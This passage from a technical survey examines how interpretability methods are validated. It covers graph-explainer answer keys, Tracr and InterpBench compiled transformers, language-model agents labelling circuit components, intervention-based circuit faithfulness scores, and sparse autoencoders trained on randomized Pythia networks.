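| Dataset | Rank correlation between match with the key and faithfulness |
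|---|---|
| Molecules with fluoride and carbonyl groups | 0.81 |
| ShapeGGen, standard version | 0.25 |
| MUTAG | 0.14 |
| Molecules with benzene rings | −0.81 |

In the benzene data, the task is to detect a benzene ring and the key is the ring's atoms. Ranking the methods by how well they match the key gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by faithfulness. SubgraphX matched the key best, but its explanations preserved the network's predictions no better than random ones. Integrated gradients was the most faithful but matched the key worst, scoring less than half as high as random choices.

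One explanation is that the network detects benzene rings by some sign other than the full set of ring atoms. Another is that a quarter of a molecule is an unfamiliar input, so the network's reaction to it reveals little about how the network treats whole molecules. AttributionLab showed that unfamiliar inputs can make this sort of test unreliable. Faber and colleagues raise the same objection and add that if either of two motifs is enough for a class and a graph contains both, removing one changes nothing, so the test would wrongly count it as unimportant. For these reasons they prefer artificial data with a known key, provided the data avoid the pitfalls. They built three new benchmarks of this kind, and no explainer did well on all three.

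Which explainer looks best depends on the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes some comparisons of graph explainers that SubgraphX won and others that the plain gradient or a similar method won. Each comparison used different datasets, networks and measures. Papers published in 2026 still grade graph explainers against planted motifs. Those scores would be much easier to interpret if the papers also reported PageRank's score on the same graphs, and whether the network's predictions change when someone alters the motif without changing the number of edges.

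## Transformers compiled from written programs

AttributionLab uses image networks with hand-chosen weights, so researchers know what the networks compute. Language models are transformers, a more complicated kind of network, and choosing a transformer's weights by hand would take far too long for most tasks. Instead, researchers can write a short program and use a compiler to generate the weights of a transformer that carries out the program's steps. They can then compare an explanation of the transformer with the program.

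### From a program to weights

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Together these lists form the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains one or more attention heads, which move information between positions by taking weighted averages. An MLP layer transforms the numbers at each position separately.

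If x is the residual stream, with one row per token, an attention head computes

- weights: A = softmax(x · W_QK · xᵀ)
- output: A · x · W_OV

The matrix W_QK determines how much each position draws on every other position, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The matrix W_OV determines which information the head copies and where in the residual stream it puts the result.

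*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. The other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

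Their main example is a program called frac_prevs, which calculates at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 if it isn't.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

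For the text "x a c x", the program works like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It builds a graph of the program's operations and their dependencies.
2. It lists every value that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the length of the text are limited.
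3. It turns each operation into a block of weights. The first line of frac_prevs becomes an MLP, and the other two lines together become one attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every result is ready before another block needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled frac_prevs model stores 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark, and one holds the running fraction. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, and this program needs an MLP first, so the opening attention layer and the final MLP do nothing.

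The compiler gets an even average by giving all selected positions the same score and multiplying the scores by 100 before the softmax. At position 3, each of the three tokens so far therefore gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3, and the later token gets almost none. The average of the marks 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3.

### What the program adds to the data

The program provides an answer key that lists which components produce the output, what each computes and in what order. Nobody could derive this key from inputs and outputs alone, because other mechanisms produce the same outputs. For example, one of the twelve numbers that encode the input is already 1 for "x" and 0 for every other token, so an attention head could average that number directly, without an MLP to mark each "x" first.

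This simpler transformer would give the same answers as the compiled one for every possible text. Erasing the output of the MLP that marks each "x" would make the compiled model answer 0 everywhere, but the simpler model has no such MLP. An explainer that reports a marking step followed by an averaging step is therefore right about the compiled model and wrong about the simpler one, but a data-based answer key would not distinguish the two cases.

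Compiled models are unusually easy to explain, however. Tracr keeps each variable in its own dimensions, so someone could work out much of the program just by looking at the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard passing a test on compiled models as a minimum requirement rather than full validation. They add that failing isn't conclusive either, because some explainers might rely on properties of trained models that compiled ones lack.

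### Making compiled models more realistic

The weights also look quite unlike those of a trained model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and that the model uses only a small part of its activations for the task. Trained networks are thought to store many features in shared dimensions, which Tracr never does. An explainer could succeed on a Tracr model and fail on a trained one.

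Lindner and colleagues had already tried to fix this by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only the compression matrix, penalising wrong outputs and any difference from the compiled model's results at each layer. For frac_prevs, 6 dimensions worked about as well as the original 14.

The result was different for a second program, which sorts numbers. The compiled model stores each number's destination using a separate dimension for every possible position, but the compressed model seemed to store the destination as a single number. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between the two models' layer outputs was only about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The program therefore no longer described the compressed model exactly, even though training had directly penalised differences between the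 layer outputs.

### Strict Interchange Intervention Training

Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer to copy the mechanism of a compiled one. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour.

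The new transformer has more attention heads than the program needs. Before training, the experimenters match each working component of the compiled model with a component in the same layer of the new one. For frac_prevs, they assign the first-layer MLP to mark each "x" and one second-layer head to average the marks, and they leave the other components unassigned.

The training method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), relies on swapping activations between inputs. The experimenters run the model on a base input but replace one component's activations with those it has on a different input, the source. They then repeat three steps:

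1. They choose a component with a job, make the same swap in both transformers and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
2. They choose a component without a job, make a swap in the new transformer and penalise any departure from the correct output for the base input.
3. They run the new transformer without a swap and penalise wrong outputs.

With "x a c x" as the base and "a x x c" as the source, the new frac_prevs model should behave as follows:

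| Run | Required output |
|---|---|
| Base input, no swap | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Source input, no swap | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
| Base input, marking MLP's activations from the source | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
| Base input, jobless head's activations from the source | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The last two rows are the important ones because a dataset can't supply them. A dataset gives the correct answer for a text, but not the correct answer when one component of the model behaves as if the text were different.

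Gupta and colleagues added the second step to an existing method, Interchange Intervention Training. Without this step, a transformer could be perfectly accurate and pass every swap test on the components with jobs while other components still influenced the output. They found that this happened. After strict training, swapping the activations of a component without a job changed the output at most 9% of the time in any of the 16 main models, and hardly ever in most of them.

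The resulting weights also look much more like those of a normally trained model. For one weight matrix in the frac_prevs model, Gupta and colleagues measured how much the distribution of weights differed from that of a normally trained model, with 0 meaning identical distributions. The Tracr model scored 6.87 and the SIIT model 0.16.

### What the training leaves open

A jobless component can still add the same number to the output for every input. Swapping can't reveal this, because the number is the same for the base and the source, but setting the component's activations to zero can. In the frac_prevs model, zeroing one jobless component changed the output 43% of the time. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A constant matters little to an explanation of how the model tells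 inputs apart, because it is the same for all of them, but removing it can change the result of a test that deletes everything outside the circuit.

The main models also had to tolerate only one jobless swap at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all jobless components with their averages, the frac_prevs model's accuracy fell to 0%, counting an answer as correct if it was within 0.05 of the original. Accuracy was 84.1% with a tolerance of 0.25 and 98.9% with 0.5. These higher figures are not very reassuring, because the correct answers lie between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

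The models that sort inputs into categories did better in this test, with accuracies between 63% and 100%. Replacing so many activations at once can put any network into an unfamiliar state, so the low figures don't prove that the circuits are wrong. For 69 models added later, the training swapped about half of the components with no assigned role at once, which makes it harder for one of them to act as a backup for another.

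SIIT treats each attention head as a unit. It controls what the head contributes, but not how the head's internal parts produce that contribution.

Despite these gaps, InterpBench can separate methods that earlier tests couldn't. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five programs that search for circuits. One of them, ACDC, works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose replacement hardly changes the result. It clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep, although the two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison on circuits found by people. ACDC also beat EAP, which estimates the importance of all connections at once from gradients, but it was not significantly better than EAP-IG, a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients.

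Part of this ranking may come from the training method. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients in SIIT models may explain the poor results of EAP and Subnetwork Probing. Both methods might do better on an ordinary model. But circuits found by people are an unreliable standard for judging these methods. In GPT-2, some components outside the best-known published circuit affected the output more than some inside it.

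### Language models as circuit explainers

Knowing which components belong to a circuit doesn't tell anyone what they do. In June 2026, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, introduced AgenticInterpBench, which tests whether language models can work this out. They took 84 InterpBench transformers, traced each component of the circuits back to the RASP program and labelled all 163 components. Each label consists of a short description and one of five role tags:

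- An indicator detects a property of a token.
- A mapper transforms each value separately.
- A combiner merges several signals.
- An aggregator summarises several positions.
- A router copies a value from one position to another.

In frac_prevs, the MLP is an indicator and the attention head is an aggregator.

The explainer is an agent called HyVE, which can run on different language models. It receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes code to observe the activations, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, making at most three attempts. It then chooses a tag and describes the component. Finally, it describes the whole circuit's task.

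| Language model | Role tag | Component description | Task description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Tags counted as right or wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. A partly correct component description got half a point. On a sample, the grades agreed well with those of two human graders.

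Most of each language model's tag score could be matched by knowing only whether a component is an MLP or an attention head. In this benchmark, indicators, mappers and combiners are always MLPs, and aggregators and routers are always attention heads. A model-free baseline that answered "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every head would be right about 72 of the 120 MLPs and 32 of the 43 heads, or 64% overall. The best language model scored 15 percentage points higher than this baseline, and the weakest scored only 3 points higher.

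The component descriptions are a harder test, but part of their answer key describes the program instead of the trained model. One agent described the averaging head in frac_prevs as attending mainly to "x" tokens, and lost half a point because the program specifies even attention to all tokens so far. But SIIT trains only the head's output, and a head that gave each "x" 20% more weight than other tokens would still be within 0.05 of every correct fraction. To know whether the agent was wrong, someone would have to look at the trained head's attention weights.

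### Could the examples alone give the task away?

A more basic doubt about the task scores is that an agent could guess the task from examples without examining the transformer. One task turns (2, 4, 6) into (6, 12, 18), and a reader may well guess from this example alone that the model multiplies each number by the length of the list. HyVE's instructions even require the language model to check its task description against at least two examples, and to give the examples priority if they conflict with the mechanism it has found.

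Khan and colleagues don't report a test in which a language model sees only the examples, which would settle whether looking at the activations helps. When they removed the observation stage from HyVE's procedure, the task score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 for Claude and from 0.83 to 0.73 for Gemini, but by only 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.02 for Qwen. This suggests that looking at the activations helps the stronger explainers. However, the agent still had to propose and test hypotheses, and poorly informed ones may have led it to a worse answer than it would have guessed from the examples.

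In another comparison, however, the more thorough investigation did not get a higher task score. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent that also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but didn't have to follow HyVE's stages. Claude Code intervened on the transformer in only 15 cases, and in 4 cases it never loaded the transformer and worked only from the examples. It still got the same task score as HyVE, 0.77, though HyVE scored higher on tags and component descriptions.

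A good guess about the task can also help someone guess what the components do. Someone who guesses that a circuit calculates the running fraction of "x" can easily suppose that the MLP marks each "x" and the head averages the marks. An examples-only baseline should therefore cover all three scores. *Pando* avoids this problem by design.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B, using ten components that earlier research had connected with adding three numbers. They built the answer key for these components by intervening on the model. For instance, one attention head nearly always attended to the first number, and switching it off reduced accuracy from 100% to 19%. They concluded that this head carries the first number to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

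Human graders rated eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini had the best description and task scores on the benchmark. Gemini often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for signals that the model being explained needed. Ten components of one circuit can't establish a general ranking, but Gemini's poor result here is a good reason not to assume that the benchmark scores carry over to ordinary models.

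### Scoring a circuit by intervention

Nobody has a program to compare with an ordinary model, so researchers usually score a proposed circuit by its effect on the output. They keep the signals on the circuit's connections, replace the signals on all other connections and check whether the model still gives the same output. There are three common replacements:

- Resampling uses the activations from a different prompt.
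- Mean replacement uses the average activations over many prompts.
- Zero replacement sets the signals to zero.

A common version of the faithfulness score for a circuit S is

F(S) = −(average over prompts x) KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_S(· | x))

Here p is the probabilities that the full model assigns to the possible outputs, and p_S is the probabilities when only the circuit is intact. The KL divergence is 0 if the two match and increases as they differ more, so the best possible score is 0. This score requires no labels or human annotation.

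*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark meant to standardise how methods for locating circuits are evaluated, also depends on this idea. According to Khan and colleagues, both of its circuit measures derive from the circuit's faithfulness to the full model.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and ten InterpBench tasks. For each task, they ran four search programs 30 times each and compared circuits of equal size from the same program. They calculated faithfulness on 100 prompts and measured behaviour on 100 others. For most tasks, behaviour meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit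 with worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness score.

The results for the four tasks in pretrained models, with resampling as the replacement, were:

| Search program | Misranked pairs | Average loss of behaviour in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| Edge-based Subnetwork Probing | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The score was therefore much better than a coin toss, and its mistakes usually led to only small losses. A loss of one or two percentage points is one or two prompts out of 100, so another set of prompts might well reverse the order of some of these pairs. The measure of behaviour is also limited, because Geng and colleagues had to isolate the circuit to see its answers, and they used resampling for that too. In effect, they compared a score based on probabilities with one based on final answers.

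Some mistakes were larger, especially with other replacements. Zero replacement misranked between 38% and 44% of the same pairs, which is not far from chance. For circuits from edge-based Subnetwork Probing, the average loss in misranked pairs with zero replacement was nearly 12 points.

Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a search program, by exchanging some connections of a known circuit for others. On an InterpBench task that swaps neighbouring items in a list, they compared the known circuit with these altered versions. Zero replacement misranked 72% of the pairs, with an average loss of 61 points, while resampling misranked only 1%, so most of the misranking came from the choice of replacement. A likely reason is that SIIT allows components outside the circuit to add a constant to the output. If they do, zeroing them removes that constant, and even the true circuit stops working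 properly.

### Why the worse circuit can score higher

The components inside a circuit keep computing during the test, but the test removes some of their inputs or replaces them with an average or with values from a different prompt. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. One circuit may score higher than another because it tolerates these changes better, even if the model relies on the other circuit.

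To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored random selections of the full model's original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new prompts. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

This is good evidence that the replacement signals can decide which circuit scores better, since the circuits stayed the same. But with so many attempts per pair, it doesn't show how often the signals are the main cause. The restored signals might also give a circuit information it couldn't compute on its own, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so the procedure isn't a better way to score circuits.

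An intervention can also mislead when one component backs up another, as in the Llama circuit for addition. One attention head carries the third number to the end of the prompt, and a second head does the same as a backup. Khan and colleagues found that switching off only the backup reduced accuracy from 100% to 98%, but switching it off when the main head was already off reduced accuracy from 75% to 41%. Removing one component at a time would therefore make the backup look unimportant, as with a graph that contains two sufficient motifs.

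### Several circuits for one behaviour

Backups also mean that a model may have no single correct circuit for a behaviour. If either of two heads is enough, a circuit with the first head and a circuit with the second can both reproduce the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) likewise found that several circuits can fit one behaviour.

Geng and colleagues found many examples. On seven of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG returned 25 to 30 different circuits of the same size, which on each task matched the full model's answers 100% of the time on average. The known circuits mostly scored slightly lower, between 97% and 100% across the ten tasks. Someone who chose a circuit by its behaviour would therefore often reject the one the model's makers had trained into it.

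Although there are many of these circuits, they may not differ much. Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing connection of each component in the known circuit to make it work in their test, which increased the circuit for the largest task from 30 connections to 587. Many of the extra connections may hardly matter, so the 30 circuits that EAP-IG found for that task could share the important connections and differ only in the others.

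A direct comparison with the program could show whether they do. An explainer would have to name the components involved and say what each one computes, and it would lose points for a circuit that gave the right answers through a different computation. This is possible for InterpBench models because SIIT determined in advance what each component would compute. In GPT-2 or Llama, even a perfect faithfulness score doesn't show which of several circuits the model normally uses.

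## Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

A compiled transformer comes with a list of its parts and what each one does, but nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model. Its neurons would make poor entries because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for better units in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then writes an English label for each feature, and a test grades the label. SAEs can earn similar average grades on trained networks and on networks that have learned nothing, so high grades alone don't show what they are supposed to show, that the SAE has found something the model learned.

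### From activations to features

SAEs are based on the hypothesis that a model can represent far more features than an activation has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. For example, an activation of two numbers can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (−1, 1.74) is twice the second direction, so one active feature is enough to describe it.

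An SAE has to find such directions from the activations alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, write the basic version as

- features: h = ReLU(W_E · x + b_E)
- reconstruction: x̂ = W_D · h + b_D
- training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖h‖₁

Here x is the activation at one token. The encoder, W_E, determines when each feature fires and how strongly. The decoder, W_D, holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The first part of the loss penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, so the SAE learns to use few of them. A common variant called TopK drops the second penalty and keeps only the k strongest features at each token.

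The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation. Neither this measure nor the training loss captures what the features mean. Someone still has to find out what each feature responds to, and an SAE may have tens of thousands of features.

### Labels and their grades

To label a feature, a program runs the model on a large collection of text, records where the feature fires and shows some of those passages to a language model, which writes a short description. The automated interpretability score then measures how well a language model can use the description to predict where the feature fires. There are three common versions:

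| Score | What the language model sees with the label | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A text | How strongly the feature fires on each token |
| Detection | Several passages | Which passages make the feature fire |
| Fuzzing | Passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marks are on the right tokens |

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two systems dominate the field, OpenAI's simulation method and Delphi, a detection-based system from the research group EleutherAI.

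Suppose a feature fires only on the word "papers", and the text is "Court papers cover old newspapers". If each word is one token, the true activations might be 0, 5, 0, 0, 0. A language model given the label "printed documents" might predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 8, because newspapers are printed too. The simulation score is the correlation between the two lists, 0.61. Given the label "the word 'papers'", the model would predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 and the score would be a perfect 1. The narrow label should score higher, because it describes the feature exactly.

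*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the simulation score as a measure of how faithfully a label represents the feature's behaviour. This is reasonable up to a point, because the score is computed against a particular model's activations and not from the data alone. But it measures only the link between text and the feature's firing. It doesn't depend on whether the model's later layers use the feature, or on whether training played any part in producing it.

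### Pythia with its learning removed

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs using the idea behind the 2018 weight-randomization test for saliency maps. They used open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input.

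| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random | Random |
| Initialization | Values before training | Values before training |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Learned |

The re-randomized weights have the same mean and variance as the learned weights they replace, so that the activations don't shrink or grow unnaturally from layer to layer.

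Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of text for each version, at every layer of the smallest models and at intervals in the larger ones. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers and kept 32 features active. They drew 100 random features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and graded them, mostly by fuzzing. Heap and colleagues summarised the results by AUROC.

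On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random versions' scores overlapped from layer to layer, while the noise control stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, but their gap with the trained version narrowed as model size increased. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on reconstruction measures such as explained variance.

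The most informative comparison is the noise control, which scores at chance even though it keeps nearly everything the model learned. The fully re-randomized model scores well with none of that learning. In all the high-scoring versions, the same token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so the score seems to depend more on consistent input than on learned weights.

The pattern is unlikely to be a fluke, since it held with SAEs trained on ten times as much text, with other dictionary sizes, and across five random seeds on the smallest model. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also trained tiny SAEs with only twice as many features as the activation has dimensions. These were clearly worse at reconstruction than the full-sized SAEs but scored about as high on interpretability. However, a sample of 100 features per SAE is small and could hide a modest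 difference between the trained and random versions.

### How many tokens a feature responds to

The labels from random and trained networks look less alike than the scores. In one randomly initialized network, a feature in layer 12 fired on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training devices and Asics running shoes. In a fully re-randomized network, a feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which is plainly wrong. By contrast, a feature from layer 8 of the trained model fired on "Development" in "Economic Development", and its label mentioned economic growth and business.

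Heap and colleagues measured this difference with token entropy. For each feature, they took the passages where it fires most strongly and calculated the share p(t) of its total activation that falls on each token t:

H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

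In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise this way. The average interpretability score had not shown this difference.

However, high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. It was consistently high in the noise control, where features fired on a mix of tokens that no label could describe. The trained model differed because some of its features had both high entropy and high scores, meaning they fired on many different tokens and a label could still predict where. In the random networks, labels scored worse for features that fired on a wider range of tokens.

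Low token entropy isn't a fault either, because a trained model has to recognise individual words somewhere. The feature for "Security" that Heap and colleagues found in the trained model's first layer may correctly describe that layer. Token entropy describes the kind of features an SAE has found, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them.

### Why random networks produce readable features

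Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that the input is already a mixture of sparse features and a random network preserves it. Suppose the input is x = D · z, where z is a long list of features, mostly zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

W · x = (W · D) · z

The features z stay the same, and only their directions change. An SAE that could recover them from the input may therefore also be able to recover them from the output.

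This hypothesis fits the single-word features well. Suppose the token "papers" has the embedding (2, 1), and a random layer multiplies it by a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (3, 0). The result is (1, 6) every time "papers" occurs, apart from whatever the attention layers mix in from other tokens. An SAE feature for the direction (1, 6) therefore detects "papers", even though nobody trained the network to recognise the word.

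The other hypothesis is that random networks make their inputs sparser, or create sparse structure that wasn't there. To test it, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 known features packed into 256 numbers, with about five features active at a time. As a control, they used random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed far fewer active features to describe the feature data than to describe the control. The researchers then passed both datasets through a small random network with a ReLU. The outputs were almost equally easy to describe sparsely, so much of their sparse structure had come from the network rather than the data. Word embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

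They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia. The noise control suggests that sparsity alone can't explain the readable labels. A network may turn noise into something sparse, but a label can predict a feature only if the feature is consistently related to the text. That relation has to come from the tokens, which favours the first hypothesis as an explanation of the interpretability scores. This is weaker evidence about reconstruction, where the two effects may work together.

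### Is the explanation of a random network wrong?

A defender of SAEs can reply that a random network does compute something simple, because it carries the identity of each word from layer to layer. A detector for "papers" would then be an accurate description of what the network does. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and the title of an earlier version of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, makes the result sound more like a success.

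Correct explanations of a trained network and a random one may be alike, as Yona and Greenfeld argued about saliency maps. Both networks can contain a direction for "papers", and a correct label for it should score highly in both. The overlap in scores therefore doesn't prove that any label is false or that SAEs are useless.

But if we accept this reply, we can no longer infer from a high average score that an SAE recovered learned computation, which is the inference that made the scores interesting. A perfect label may describe only the identity of an input word. Someone who reads the label "the word 'papers'" learns that this direction tracks the word, but nearly any network that takes words as input could be expected to have such a direction. Heap and colleagues likewise conclude only that the usual averages can't establish that SAEs find more than this in trained models. They don't claim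 that SAEs find nothing more.

### Tests that random networks fail

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores effectively distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. This partly agrees with the results of Heap and colleagues, in which random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low.

Models trained on chess records show a much larger difference. Chess moves are written as short pieces of text, and a model has to keep track of the board to predict legal ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, summarises a 2024 test of how well SAE features match known facts about the board, such as which piece is on a square. Coverage measures how well a single feature can identify each fact. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered in new games using only features that were right at least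 95% of the time in training games.

| What reads the activations | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from the activations. The probes' high scores show that the activations contain the information and that the SAEs recovered only part of it.

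Heap and colleagues suggest that language and chess differ because rare concepts in language tend to be meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a fork isn't necessarily rare. A simpler reason may be that the current position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a feature that recognises a single move can't identify the state of the board. Although the answer key still comes from the data, a network that only passes its input along can't recover most of it, so a random network can't easily match it.

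Karvonen and colleagues, who knew of the results on Pythia, made their own comparison with SAEs of about 16,000 features on one layer of the 1-billion-parameter model. One set came from the trained model and the other from the model at initialization. The results depended heavily on the measure:

- In automated interpretability, the SAEs on the trained model scored only slightly higher. Both sets did far better than the raw numbers in the residual stream.
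- In sparse probing, which tests how well a few features identify a concept such as a profession or a language, the trained model's SAEs were clearly better.
- In spurious correlation removal, the experimenters train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, delete features linked to gender and check whether the classifier can now tell the professions apart. The trained model's SAEs were clearly better here too.
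- In targeted probe perturbation, deleting the features for one class should harm only the classifier for that class. The random model's SAEs scored higher.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the last result, because classifiers on the random model are less accurate to begin with. They designed these measures to compare SAEs trained on the same model, not on different ones.

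They also trained linear probes directly on the residual stream, without an SAE. These probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Probes on an untrained network presumably do this well because individual words often reveal that a text is German or that a biography is about a nurse. Someone who saw 84% without the comparison might well conclude that the network had learned these concepts.

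The slight advantage in interpretability scores doesn't contradict the overlap that Heap and colleagues found. Karvonen and colleagues used detection while the main results on Pythia used fuzzing, and small gaps are also hard to interpret. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested how much such scores depend on the text collection, the examples drawn and the model that writes the labels, and concluded that such choices account for most of the variation in scores.

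Results on image models also suggest that some measures are less trustworthy than others. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using photographs in which people had marked concepts. Scores for how well features matched the marked concepts were much lower for both baselines, but the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on another measure, CKNNA.

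### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

The comparisons with random networks change the model and train the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the trained model and making part of the SAE random. Similar scores have a different meaning in the two tests:

| Test | Model | SAE | If the scores stay high |
|---|---|---|---|
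| Heap and colleagues | Random | Trained | The score doesn't require a model that has learned anything |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Partly random | The score doesn't require an SAE that has learned all its parts |

A partly random SAE still takes a trained model's activations as input, so it can capture structure that the model learned. The survey on superposition mentions a similar earlier finding that random directions showed coherent patterns in the passages that activated them most about as often as trained neurons did.

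Before testing a real model, Korznikov and colleagues checked whether SAEs can find features that are known to exist. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with the correct settings: 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

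In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance.

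TopK's success shows that the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better than the other designs because it limits the number of features at every token, which allows fewer alternative solutions. BatchTopK, for example, applies its limit to a whole batch, so it can use more features on some tokens than on others. In any case, a good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the features that produced the activations.

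The artificial features were independent, which real ones surely aren't. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average similarity between a true feature and its best match of 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many features were active. The other designs averaged between 0.31 and 0.50.

### How random were the frozen parts?

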